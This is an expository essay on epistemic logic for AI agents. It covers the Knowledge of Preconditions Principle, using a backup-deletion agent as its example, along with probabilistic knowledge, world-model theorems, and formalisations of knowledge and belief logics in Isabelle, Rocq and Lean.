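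The general theorem needs two definitions. A fact p is a necessary condition for an action if p is true at every point of the system where the agent performs the action. An action is conscious if the agent's local state settles whether the agent performs it, so that at any two points with the same local state the agent either acts at both or at neither. (Despite the name, this requires no awareness.)

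Under the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, if p is a necessary condition for an agent to take a conscious action, then the agent's knowing p is also a necessary condition.

The proof takes five lines:

1. Take any point (r, t) where the agent performs the action.
2. Take any point (r′, t′) of the system that looks the same to the agent.
3. The local state settles whether the agent acts, so the agent also performs the action at (r′, t′).
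4. Since p is necessary for the action, p is true at (r′, t′).
5. Lines 2 to 4 apply to every point that looks the same as (r, t), so by definition the agent knows p at (r, t).

The principle doesn't depend on the type of network, the presence of clocks or the purpose of the action, and Moses also applies it outside computing. For example, if a jellyfish never stings itself, the cell that fires the sting must know that it isn't touching the jellyfish's own body. Similarly, if a legal system jails only the guilty, its judges must know who is guilty.

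### The backup agent in four runs

Suppose the backup agent's program is to delete the backup at midnight if it has received an approval message. Consider four runs:

| Run | What happens before midnight | Agent's local state at midnight | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The operator approves and the message arrives | "00:00, approval message" | Deletes |
| Lost | The operator approves but the message gets lost | "00:00, no message" | Keeps the backup |
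| Refused | The operator refuses and sends nothing | "00:00, no message" | Keeps the backup |
| Forged | The operator refuses and an attacker sends a fake approval | "00:00, approval message" | Deletes |

In a system that contains only Delivered, Lost and Refused, the agent deletes only in Delivered, where the operator has approved, so approval is a necessary condition for deletion. The program is deterministic, so deletion is a conscious action. By the principle, the agent deletes only when it knows of the approval. In Lost, the operator has approved but the agent doesn't know it, because Lost and Refused look the same to the agent. It keeps the backup, as the cash machine kept Alice's money.

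Adding Forged to the system breaks the proof at line 4. We can still choose midnight in Delivered at line 1, and we can now choose midnight in Forged at line 2. Line 3 still holds, since the agent deletes the backup there too. Line 4 relies on approval being necessary for deletion, but the operator refused in Forged. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this system. The agent also no longer knows in Delivered that the operator approved, even though the operator did approve and nobody forged anything in that run.

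The principle also helps fix the design. Suppose all four runs can happen and the company insists that the agent never delete without approval. "No message" also occurs in Refused, and "approval message" also occurs in Forged, so a deterministic agent with these local states can meet the requirement only by never deleting anything. A more intelligent program doesn't help if it gets the same information. The designer has to change the information, for example by having the operator sign each approval so that a forged one looks different.

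A design that treats silence as approval has a similar problem. Nataf and colleagues study systems in which processes convey information by not sending a message. If a server reports each of the operator's refusals but might crash, the agent can infer from silence only that the operator has approved or the server has crashed. One of their results implies that the agent can rely on silence if more servers are silent than can crash, provided each would have reported a refusal unless it had crashed. For example, two silent servers are enough if at most one can crash.

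### Actions that several agents coordinate

If two agents each hold a copy of the backup and must delete both copies at the same moment or not at all, each has to know that the other is deleting. Moses applies the principle repeatedly to show that any necessary condition for either deletion must be common knowledge between them. Halpern and Moses proved that agents can't attain common knowledge when communication isn't guaranteed. So if the agents learn of the approval through messages that can get lost, no protocol ever lets them delete both copies under this rule.

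Acting in order requires less knowledge. Suppose an auditor may log an approval only after the operator gives it, and the agent may delete only after the auditor has logged it. If the auditor and the agent remember what they have done, then when the agent deletes, it must know that the auditor knows of the approval.

### Agents that act at random

Language models usually violate the premise that the same local state leads to the same action. They calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text and draw one at random using those probabilities, so the same input can lead to a deletion in one run and not in another.

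Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, study agents of this sort. In their smallest example, an agent has one possible starting state and performs one of two actions, each with probability ½. "The agent is performing the first action" is a necessary condition for performing the first action. But the agent's local state is the same for both actions, so the agent doesn't know which one it is performing, and the principle fails.

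The conclusion still holds for facts settled before the draw, such as whether the operator has approved. Suppose the agent sometimes deletes the backup when it has no message, and the operator has refused in some run with no message. The draw doesn't depend on the operator, so there is a possible run in which the operator refuses and the agent deletes anyway. Approval is then not necessary for deletion. So if the model includes every possible draw and approval is necessary, the agent knows of the approval whenever it deletes. A model built only from past logs may lack the run in which the agent deletes after a refusal, because the logs might by chance show one deletion after a lost approval and none after a refusal.

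One repair is to include the random number behind each draw in the local state. The local state then determines the action, so the original proof applies. The agent now "knows" how the draw came out, which is harmless if the state includes only the number for the current draw. But if the software generates all its random numbers from a single seed and the modeller includes the seed, the agent "knows" the result of every future draw. This violates Moses's rule of thumb, because the language model can't use the seed to decide anything.

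Zamir and Moses replace knowledge with a degree of belief, the probability of p given the agent's local state. Their main theorem is that the agent's average degree of belief in p when it acts equals the probability that p is true when it acts. The theorem applies to finite systems in which agents know the time and perform the action at most once per run. It also assumes that p and the action are statistically independent given the local state, which holds if the local state determines the action or if the past determines p.

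The proof splits up the cases by local state, with s ranging over the states in which the agent acts:

P(p | action) = Σ P(s | action) · P(p | s, action) = Σ P(s | action) · P(p | s)

The first step uses the law of total probability, and the second uses independence. P(p | s) is the agent's degree of belief in p when it is in state s, so the sum is its average degree of belief in p when it acts.

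In their main example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same time, and each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if he gets at least one. He also replies "Yes" or "No" to tell her whether he will fire. Alice fires whatever she hears:

| What Alice hears | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
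| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average degree of belief that Bob is firing is 0.99, which is also the probability that he fires when she does. But in 0.9% of cases, she fires while certain that he isn't firing. If she held fire after a "No", the success rate would rise to about 99.9%.

A requirement that 99% of deletions have approval therefore still allows an agent to delete the backup in one case out of a hundred while certain that the operator had refused. The agent's degree of belief also doesn't have to reach 99% very often. It could be 100% in 1% of deletions and about 98.99% in the rest. Zamir and Moses prove a weaker guarantee: if p is true with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its degree of belief in p is at least 1 − ε. For the 99% requirement, this means a degree of belief of at least 90% in at least 90% of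 deletions. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee can require a high degree of belief at every deletion, which under the same independence assumption also guarantees the overall rate.

These probabilities come from the model too. Some choices, such as whether an attacker forges a message, have no obvious probability. Zamir and Moses fix all such choices in advance and treat each combination as a separate system, so a developer would have to prove the requirement for each system.

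### Theorems that capable agents contain a model of the world

The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle starts from a rule about one action and derives knowledge of one fact. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from general competence and derive a model of the whole environment. They assume that:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
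- The agent always sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- For every goal with up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

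√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.092 if its failure rate is ½.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the observer wants to find out how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. The observer asks the robot either to raise its left arm and then push the door 100 times with at most k openings, or to raise its right arm and then push it 100 times with more than k openings. The right arm is the better choice when k is small, and the left when k is large. If the door opens 30% of the time, a perfect robot switches from right to left at around k = 30. The observer can therefore estimate the probability from which arm the robot raises at different values of k, without seeing the door. An imperfect robot may switch somewhat early or late, but if it switched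 at 70 it would fail too often.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent of this type needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how good it is. However, their method did work on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model was low even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

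*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and can't see the full state, as long as the failure rate is below ½. An agent with a failure rate of ½ could choose between the two arms by flipping a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing.

The theorem in Levine's account concerns competence at one task under many changes to the environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the task with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects with nodes marking the agent's decision and its score (utility). They assume that the agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment variables behind the score, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. They also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment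 behaves and that the agent is told what has changed. If the agent decides optimally after every change to individual variables and every random mixture of such changes, then for almost all diagrams its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the score. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the causal model recovered from its decisions is approximate and may lack some weak causal links.

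Their proof also uses the point where the agent switches decisions. Suppose that treating a patient is better than waiting by an unknown amount x after one change, and that waiting is better by 1 after another. The observer tells the agent that the first change has happened with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The agent switches from waiting to treating when qx = 1 − q, so if it switches at q = ¼, then x = 3. The observer combines many such measurements to work out the probabilities and the graph.

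All these theorems prove that the policy contains a model in the sense that someone who had the whole policy could calculate the model from it. Richens and Everitt call the policy and the model "informationally equivalent". Richens and colleagues say that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The model is therefore ascribed to the agent, even when the agent is a trained network.

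K and these theorems also describe different things. If every run of a system follows the same transition probabilities, by necessitation every agent in it knows them, including a thermostat. The modeller can use K to distinguish a competent agent from a thermostat here only by including runs with different transition probabilities. Conversely, a policy can encode the transition probabilities while the agent knows very little about its current situation. Cifuentes's theorem applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, and he notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. A backup agent's policy might encode exactly how often operators approve deletions, although the agent does not know whether tonight's operator has approved.

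Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result about memory that is closer to Moses's principle. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether the operator's log will show an approval. The probability of an approval is 90% after one history and 10% after another, and both histories end with the same observation. If the agent's memory is also the same after both, it has to bet the same way and wins half its bets on average. An agent that could tell the histories apart would win 90%. Good performance therefore limits how often an agent's memory can be the same after histories that call for different bets. As in the proof of Moses's principle, the agent behaves the same way in two situations it can't tell apart, and is wrong in one of them. But Nayebi's theorem allows for random choices and occasional mistakes.

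Nayebi also shows limits on what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour. Perfect bets on yes-or-no questions show only whether a probability is above or below ½, so an observer who wants the exact probability has to offer the agent bets against lotteries with known odds. Even a perfect model of what each action leads to doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

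### Is this really knowledge?

One objection to the runs-and-systems definition is that it makes knowledge too easy to have. Moses himself gives the example of a lamp switch. When the switch is off, it knows that the lamp isn't lit. If the modeller has left out runs with a burnt-out bulb or a broken cord, the switch also knows that the lamp is lit when it is on; otherwise it doesn't. The switch contains no representation of the lamp, and what it knows depends on which runs the modeller includes.

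Moses accepts this and calls the definition "completely external", but replies that designers need this notion. They have to make sure that an agent gets enough information to act correctly, and whether it does so does not depend on how the agent stores the information or whether it has a mind. The four runs of the backup agent support his point, because without better information no program could safely delete anything, however it worked internally.

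The reply is convincing for design, but it doesn't show that an agent understands what it is said to know. Moses says a designer must also make sure that the agent detects what it knows, and the definition doesn't cover that. For example, if the operator encrypts the approval with a given public key, the encrypted text can stand for only one message, so by the definition the agent knows what the message says even without the decryption key.

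Proofs of ignorance are therefore stronger than proofs of knowledge in one respect. If an agent doesn't know p in this sense, no agent with the same local state can reliably tell whether p is true, however intelligent it is. A developer who proves that a model can't distinguish a test from real use doesn't have to worry that a smarter model could do so with the same inputs, although the proof still depends on having the right list of runs. A proof that a model "knew" its medical advice was wrong would show only that the text in front of the model ruled out the advice being right. The model might have been unable to work that out.

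## Putting epistemic logic into Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Isabelle, Rocq and Lean have no built-in knowledge operator K. Their logics provide "and", "not", "for all" and functions, and anyone who wants to prove something about knowledge has to define K from these.

The obvious way to define "the agent knows" in Isabelle, as a function from `bool` (true or false) to `bool`, fails because the function receives only a statement's truth value. If "the operator has approved" and "the disk is full" are both true, they are the same input, so an agent that knows one also knows the other. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, have their students prove this collapse in Isabelle before teaching them a better definition.

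Logicians call a representation of one logic inside another an embedding. Deep and shallow embeddings both avoid the collapse, but they suit different proofs.

### Deep and shallow embeddings

A deep embedding treats formulas as data. From, Jensen and Villadsen (2021), in *Formalized Soundness and Completeness of Epistemic Logic*, declare a datatype whose values are formulas and then define truth as a function on it. Abridged, their Isabelle theory contains:

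```
datatype 'i fm = Pro id | Imp ‹'i fm› ‹'i fm› | K 'i ‹'i fm› | ...

(M, s ⊨ Pro x) = π M s x
(M, s ⊨ K i p) = (∀t ∈ 𝒦 M i s. M, t ⊨ p)
```

The first line lists the forms a formula can take, such as an atomic proposition, an implication, or K with an agent and a smaller formula. The model M contains a table π of which propositions hold in which worlds, and a function 𝒦 that gives the worlds an agent considers possible. The last line is the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, with t ranging over the worlds that agent i considers possible in world s.

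A shallow embedding has no datatype of formulas. A proposition is itself a function from worlds to truth values, so "the operator has approved" is the function that returns "true" for exactly the worlds with an approval. If i is the type of worlds, a proposition has the type `i ⇒ bool`. With K in place of their box symbol, the definitions that Benzmüller and colleagues use are:

```
¬φ       =  λw. ¬(φ w)
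K φ      =  λw. ∀v. R w v ⟶ φ v
valid φ  =  ∀w. φ w
```

Here `λw.` introduces a function that takes a world w, and `R w v` means that the agent cannot rule out v when it is in w. Each agent has its own R. The collapse disappears because "the operator has approved" and "the disk is full" can both be true in the actual world but differ in truth value in other worlds, so they are different functions.

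Shallow embeddings make it easier to prove particular statements about knowledge. Once Isabelle unfolds the definitions, K approved becomes "for all v, if R w v then approved v". This contains nothing specific to epistemic logic, so Isabelle's general tools can work on it. Sledgehammer sends the statement to external automatic provers, and Nitpick searches for a small countermodel.

Deep embeddings are better than shallow ones for proving things about the logic itself. The theorem "every provable formula is true in every model" is about all formulas, and its proof uses induction over how they are built. A user of a shallow embedding can quantify over all functions from worlds to truth values, but cannot do induction over formulas, because Isabelle represents only their meanings. However, Benzmüller and Reiche (2021) point out in *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common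 Knowledge* that deep embeddings typically require technical inductive proofs, which get in the way of automation.

A team that uses both deep and shallow embeddings has two definitions of truth, which might disagree. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (higher-order logic, the logic of Isabelle/HOL), Benzmüller (2025) therefore embeds one modal logic (a logic with operators such as K or "necessarily") in both ways and uses Isabelle to prove that the embeddings agree. He compares two shallow versions. In the "maximal" one, a proposition takes as arguments the set of worlds, the relation R, the table of atomic facts and the current world. In the "minimal" one, it takes only the current world, and the rest is fixed. He conjectures that the minimal version suits some reasoning tasks better.

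*First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends these proofs of agreement to formulas that quantify over individuals. Such formulas can distinguish "the agent knows that some operator has approved" from "there is a particular operator who the agent knows has approved".

### Machine-checked facts about epistemic logics

From and colleagues prove that a basic epistemic logic is sound and complete. Its rules are ordinary propositional logic plus distribution and necessitation, the first two S5 laws. Soundness means that every provable formula is true in every world of every model. Completeness is the converse, that every such true formula is provable, so no rules are missing. The logic lacks the truth law (whatever an agent knows is true), so its K could equally stand for belief.

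Isabelle proves soundness almost automatically by checking that each rule preserves truth. Completeness takes more work:

1. Suppose that nobody can derive p. Then ¬p on its own is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it.
2. Go through all formulas one at a time, adding each one that keeps the set consistent. The result is a maximal consistent set.
3. Build a model whose worlds are all the maximal consistent sets. In world S, an agent considers possible every world that contains all the formulas the agent knows according to S.
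4. Prove that a formula is true in a world exactly when it belongs to that set. The set from step 2 contains ¬p, so p is false there and not true in every model.

Step 2 needs a list of all formulas, so the theorem assumes countably many agents. From's theory in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public library, also covers stronger logics, including S5.

In *Interactive Theorem Proving for Logic and Information*, Villadsen, From and colleagues (2022) extend the deep embedding to public announcement logic, which adds formulas of the form [!r] p, meaning "after a truthful public announcement of r, p is true". If r is false, nobody can announce it truthfully, so [!r] p counts as true.

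The completeness proof translates announcements away. For atomic r and p, [!r] K p is equivalent to r → K(r → p), so an agent will know p after hearing r if it already knows that r implies p. The translation repeats such steps until no announcement remains, and the earlier completeness theorem covers the resulting formula. Public announcements therefore do not let this logic express anything new, although they make many statements shorter.

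*Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (Gamboa Guzman and Rozier, 2024) builds on From's theory to prove soundness and completeness for S4.2, the knowledge part of Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief. S4.2 replaces S5's negative introspection with a weaker law. In its models, if an agent in world x considers both y and z possible, some world must be possible from both y and z. This condition makes completeness harder to prove because it requires a further world, whereas the conditions for S4 and S5 only require extra links between existing worlds. The proof has to show that everything the agent knows in y is consistent with everything it knows in z. The paper does not formalise Stalnaker's belief operator, because From's theory has no operator for belief.

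*Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic in Coq* (Hagemeier, 2021) uses Rocq, then called Coq, to formalise a logic with the axiom A → K A. In ordinary logic this would make the agent omniscient. But in intuitionistic logic a statement counts as true only once somebody has constructed a proof of it, so the axiom means that whoever has a proof of A knows A. The usual law K A → A fails, because someone can know that a proof exists without having one. In Hagemeier's example, Bob uses a cryptographic protocol to convince Alice that he has solved a sudoku, without revealing the solution. Alice then knows that there is a solution but can't produce it.

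Hagemeier proved completeness and also decidability, meaning that an algorithm can determine which formulas are provable. The completeness proof took two pages in the original paper and about 600 lines in his formal version. Reusing the axiom elsewhere is risky, because adding the classical rule that every statement is either true or false makes K A equivalent to A.

Bruno Bentzen formalised a completeness proof for S5 in Lean. Villadsen and colleagues note that his version has a single necessity operator instead of one K for each agent. They also mention two Lean formalisations of S5 with several agents and public announcements, one by Paula Neeley and one by Jiatu Li. Neeley includes a proof system with announcements. Li proves that the translation steps are correct, but does not prove that a proof system containing them is complete.

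### The wise men puzzle

A king puts a white or black spot on the forehead of each of three wise men, a, b and c. Each man can see the others' spots but not his own. The king announces that at least one spot is white, then asks each man in turn whether he knows the colour of his own spot. After first a and then b say that they don't know, c knows that his spot is white.

There are eight ways to colour the spots. In the table, "WBB" means that a's spot is white and the other two are black.

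| Public announcement | Worlds it removes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| King: at least one spot is white | BBB | WWW, WWB, WBW, WBB, BWW, BWB, BBW |
| a: I don't know my colour | WBB | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW, BWB, BBW |
| b: I don't know my colour | WWB, BWB | WWW, WBW, BWW, BBW |

In WBB, a would see two black spots and conclude that his own was white, so his answer rules out that world. In WWB, b can't tell WWB from WBB by looking, but a's answer has ruled out WBB, so b would know that his spot was white. His answer therefore rules out WWB. The same reasoning, with BBB in place of WBB, rules out BWB. In all four remaining worlds, c's spot is white.

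### Why the embedding carries the set of worlds

Suppose all three spots are white. Before a answers, c can't rule out WWB, so "c knows that his spot is white" is false in WWW. After b answers, it is true in WWW, although no spot has changed colour. A function from worlds to truth values assigns only one value to WWW, so it can't represent this proposition.

The proposition needs another input, the set D of worlds that the announcements have left in play. Reiche and Benzmüller (2020), in *Public Announcement Logic in HOL*, therefore change the type of a proposition from `i ⇒ bool` to `(i ⇒ bool) ⇒ i ⇒ bool`, where the first argument is D. With slightly different variable names, their definitions are:

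```
K r φ   =  λD w. ∀v. (D v ∧ r w v) ⟶ φ D v
[!φ] ψ  =  λD w. φ D w ⟶ ψ (λv. D v ∧ φ D v) w
```

K now checks only worlds still in D. The announcement operator first checks that φ is true in the current world, then evaluates ψ with D reduced to the worlds where φ was true. The other operators pass D on unchanged. This puts the embedding between Benzmüller's two extremes, because a proposition takes the set of worlds as an argument but not the whole model. The deep embedding by Villadsen and colleagues keeps all the worlds and deletes the agents' links to those that the announcement rules out.

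Reiche and Benzmüller at first mistakenly defined a formula as valid if it is true in every world when D contains all worlds. Under this definition, Nitpick found a two-world counterexample to the standard rule that a valid formula remains valid after any announcement. Suppose p is true in only one of two worlds and the agent can't tell them apart. "The agent doesn't know p" is then true in both worlds, but announcing p makes it false. The corrected definition requires a valid formula to be true in every world of D, for every possible D.

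For the same reason, a truthful announcement can make itself false. If someone tells the backup agent "the operator has approved and you don't know it", the message may be true when sent but is false once the agent receives it. Isabelle proves this for every atomic fact p.

### Proving the puzzle

Reiche and Benzmüller give Isabelle axioms rather than a list of worlds: it is common knowledge that at least one spot is white, and that if one man's spot is black, each of the others knows that it is. "Common knowledge" needs a precise definition because "everyone knows that everyone knows" continues without end. Higher-order logic allows a short one, in which a world matters for common knowledge if every transitive relation that includes all the agents' links connects it to the current world. First-order logic can't express this because it can't quantify over relations.

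The puzzle then becomes a single theorem:

```
[!¬(K a white_a ∨ K a ¬white_a)]
  [!¬(K b white_b ∨ K b ¬white_b)]  K c white_c
```

Isabelle proves it automatically. The proof uses only three of the six axioms about who can see whom, those for a seeing b, a seeing c and b seeing c, so c could solve the puzzle without seeing the other men. The theorem also covers models with any number of worlds, including models where the men are uncertain about matters unrelated to the spots. In their later paper, Benzmüller and Reiche prove the puzzle automatically for four men and add a proof that the embedding is sound.

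Reiche and Benzmüller expect specialised model checkers to be faster than their embedding on problems like this. But the embedding takes only about 50 lines, and a user can extend it with quantifiers or prove theorems about the logic in the same system.

### The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle for every system

According to the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, if a fact is necessary for an agent's conscious action, the agent must know that fact when it acts. The following is an unexecuted sketch of how someone could state this in Isabelle:

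```
(* Unexecuted sketch, not from a published theory *)

definition knows where
  "knows S loc p x ≡ ∀y∈S. loc y = loc x ⟶ p y"

theorem preconditions:
  assumes "∀x∈S. acts x ⟶ p x"
      and "∀x∈S. ∀y∈S. loc x = loc y ⟶ acts x = acts y"
  shows "∀x∈S. acts x ⟶ knows S loc p x"
```

S is the set of points in a system, `loc` gives the agent's local state at each point, and `acts` is true where the agent performs the action. The first assumption makes p necessary for the action, and the second makes the action conscious. The definition is Reiche and Benzmüller's K, with S in place of D and "has the same local state" as the relation between worlds.

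Isabelle treats S, `loc`, `acts` and p as arbitrary, so the theorem would cover every system, agent, action and fact, including systems with infinitely many points. A model checker could confirm the principle for the four runs of the backup agent and then for other finite systems, but it could never cover every system by checking them one at a time. p can be any function on points, so it could also be a claim about another agent's knowledge or about a probability.

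To apply the theorem to the backup agent, a developer would define S and `loc` and prove the two assumptions. As before, the first assumption fails if S includes the run with a forged approval.

### Combining knowledge, obligation and action

Rules for AI systems often mix knowledge with obligation, as in "if the agent has deleted a backup, the operator ought to know". LogiKEy, short for Logic and Knowledge Engineering, is a method for building logics that combine the two. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) divides the work into three layers on top of higher-order logic. The lowest contains embedded logics, the middle contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and the top contains applications. If an application gives an absurd result, the user can change the theory or even the logic under it.

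Shallow embeddings make it easy to combine logics. An obligation operator O can have the same form as K, with a relation that links each world to the worlds where everyone does what they ought to. Since O and K both turn propositions into propositions, O(K deleted) needs no new definition. Actions can require more work. To combine O with public announcements, for example, the user has to redefine O so that it also carries the set of worlds.

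The user still has to choose the right logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto test standard deontic logic, a simple logic of obligation, on a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be true that Jones tells them to expect him if he goes.
3. If Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. Jones stays at home.

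These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them to expect him". One natural translation is O g, O(g → t), ¬g → O ¬t and ¬g. The first two formulas imply O t, and the last two imply O ¬t. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so the translation is inconsistent. The other three standard translations, which put "ought" in different places in the second and third sentences, are consistent, but each makes at least one sentence redundant.

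More elaborate logics have a two-place operator for "t is obligatory given g". They matter for AI because many rules concern what to do after breaking another rule, such as "don't delete a backup without approval, but if you have done so, report it". The 2019 paper applies LogiKEy to a case of this kind from the EU's data protection law and to an ethical theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth.

The 2019 paper also proposes using LogiKEy inside AI systems. One component, which could be a neural network, suggests actions, and a separate "ethical reasoner" checks them against explicit rules before the system carries them out.

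Recent LogiKEy publications deal mainly with law. In 2025, Lawniczak and colleagues automated a logic of the right to know, with operators for actions. Also in 2025, Lawniczak and Benzmüller analysed how the EU's AI Act expresses notions such as obligation and possibility. Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich published two papers on mental privacy in 2026. That year Benzmüller also moved one of LogiKEy's best-known examples, a formalisation of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, from Isabelle to Lean 4, which shows that the method does not depend on one prover.

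### Logics and stipulated scenarios

The completeness theorems are about logics and don't depend on any facts about agents, whereas the wise men theorem is about a stipulated scenario. Reiche and Benzmüller state the rules of the puzzle with Isabelle's `axiomatization` command, which accepts statements without proof. If the king lies and all three spots are black, wise man a sees two black spots and confidently gives the wrong colour. The theorem is still true, but its axioms don't describe what happened.

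Stipulated axioms can also contradict each other, in which case every statement follows from them. The automatic prover LEO-II found a contradiction that people had missed in Gödel's original axioms for his argument about God. Nitpick can show that axioms are consistent by finding a model of them, but consistent axioms can still be false of a particular machine. Language models can now draft formalisations from ordinary text, and Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto use Nitpick to look for unintended countermodels to the drafts. A person still has to judge whether the definitions capture what the text means.

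None of these formalisations proves anything about a deployed AI system. The knowledge in them is ascribed, because an agent's K depends on the worlds and relations a user wrote down. For an agent built on a language model, someone would have to supply S and `loc` and show that the real system never leaves S. LogiKEy's ethical reasoner also needs an accurate description of the situation. If that description wrongly includes an approval from the operator, the reasoner can produce a valid proof that deleting the backup is permitted.

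## Belief, error and limited reasoning

A backup agent that accepts a forged approval acts as if the operator had approved. It doesn't know that the operator approved, because the operator didn't. Logicians describe such an agent with formulas about belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false.

### Beliefs that can be false

An agent knows p when p is true in every situation it can't rule out. It believes p when p is true in every situation it takes seriously, and the modeller chooses these from the situations the agent can't rule out. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* represents this with a set W of possible worlds and a subset W′ that the agent considers possible. The actual world may lie outside W′, in which case the agent's beliefs can be false.

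The agent can't tell the run Delivered, which has a real approval, from the run Forged, which has a fake one. If the modeller puts Delivered in W′ and leaves Forged out, then in both runs the agent believes that the operator has approved. This belief is true in Delivered but false in Forged.

Logicians call the logic of this kind of belief KD45. It keeps distribution, necessitation and both introspection laws from S5, with B in place of K. It replaces the truth law, K p → p, with a weaker law called consistency, B p → ¬B ¬p, which means an agent never believes both p and not-p. Consistency holds as long as W′ contains at least one world. If W′ were empty, every statement would count as true in all of its worlds, so the agent would believe everything.

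A KD45 agent can have false beliefs, but it can't suspect that any of its beliefs are false. All of the agent's beliefs are true in every world of W′, so the agent believes that each of them is correct. A modeller needs degrees of belief to describe an agent that thinks p is probably true but allows that it may be false.

### Believing as not knowing that one doesn't know

In 2006 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a logic that contains both K and B. In this logic, knowledge obeys every S5 law except negative introspection, which fails for people with false beliefs. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher, 2014) gives the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She doesn't know that it is on Thursday, since that is false, and she doesn't know that she lacks this knowledge.

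Five axioms connect knowledge and belief:

- Consistency: B p → ¬B ¬p
- Knowledge implies belief: K p → B p
- Positive transparency: B p → K B p
- Negative transparency: ¬B p → K ¬B p
- Strong belief: B p → B K p

Together they imply that B p is equivalent to ¬K ¬K p. In words, an agent believes p exactly when it doesn't know that it doesn't know p. The proof from left to right takes four lines:

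1. Suppose the agent believes p.
2. By strong belief, it believes that it knows p.
3. By consistency, it doesn't believe that it doesn't know p.
4. Since the agent believes whatever it knows, it doesn't know that it doesn't know p.

For the other direction, start with an agent that lacks the belief:

1. Suppose the agent doesn't believe p.
2. By negative transparency, it knows that it doesn't believe p.
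3. By necessitation, it knows the axiom that knowing p implies believing p.
4. By distribution, it knows that it doesn't know p.

So an agent believes p exactly when it doesn't know that it doesn't know p. Gamboa Guzman and Rozier state this equivalence but do not prove it in Isabelle. The proof doesn't use positive transparency in either direction, and *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that this axiom follows from the others. The paper also shows that the provable formulas whose only modal operator is B are exactly the theorems of KD45.

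Suppose the backup agent checks the signature on each approval, and the check may be broken:

| World | What has happened | Worlds the agent can't rule out | Knows of an approval? | Believes in one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The operator approved and the check works | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky | The operator approved but the check is broken | All three | No | Yes |
| Fooled | The operator refused, and the broken check accepts a fake | All three | No | Yes |

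In Lucky and Fooled, the agent can't rule out Normal, where it would know. So it doesn't know that it doesn't know, which counts as believing. Lucky also shows that a true belief needn't be knowledge in this logic.

The example works only if the agent can rule out Fooled when it is in Normal but can't rule out Normal when it is in Fooled. This asymmetry can't arise in the runs-and-systems model, because having the same local state is a symmetric relation. Knowledge in that model obeys negative introspection, meaning that an agent that doesn't know p always knows that it doesn't. Stalnaker's equivalence would then make every belief knowledge, so no belief could be false. Anyone who defines a machine's knowledge by its local state therefore has to model false beliefs another way, for example by choosing a set W′.

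### The contested axioms

Strong belief is probably the most controversial axiom, because it limits the logic to beliefs that amount to certainty. Someone who says "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure" doesn't believe that they know it. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016) argue in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* that the axiom also fits badly with "knowledge implies belief". If knowing p means holding evidence that guarantees p, then knowing p plausibly implies believing it, but people can be certain of p without being certain that they already hold such evidence. If knowing p only means that such evidence exists, strong belief becomes the sensible rule that people should be certain only of what they think they could establish. But knowledge then no longer implies belief, because the agent may never come across the evidence.

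Bjorndahl and Özgün use separate operators for what an agent knows and what it could come to know. With two further principles, they can define belief in terms of these operators. Belief obeys the logic KD45 and knowledge obeys S5, so their system allows false beliefs while keeping the kind of knowledge that an agent's local state determines.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection for knowledge using the example of someone judging the height of a distant tree. Suppose an agent knows that its estimates can be off by a centimetre, and therefore knows that if the tree were 101 cm tall, the agent wouldn't know that the tree isn't 100 cm tall. Suppose the agent also knows that the tree isn't 100 cm tall. By positive introspection, it knows that it knows this, so it can infer that the tree isn't 101 cm tall. The same reasoning rules out 102 cm, then 103 cm, and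 eventually every greater height, including the true one. The argument also applies to a machine with an imprecise sensor.

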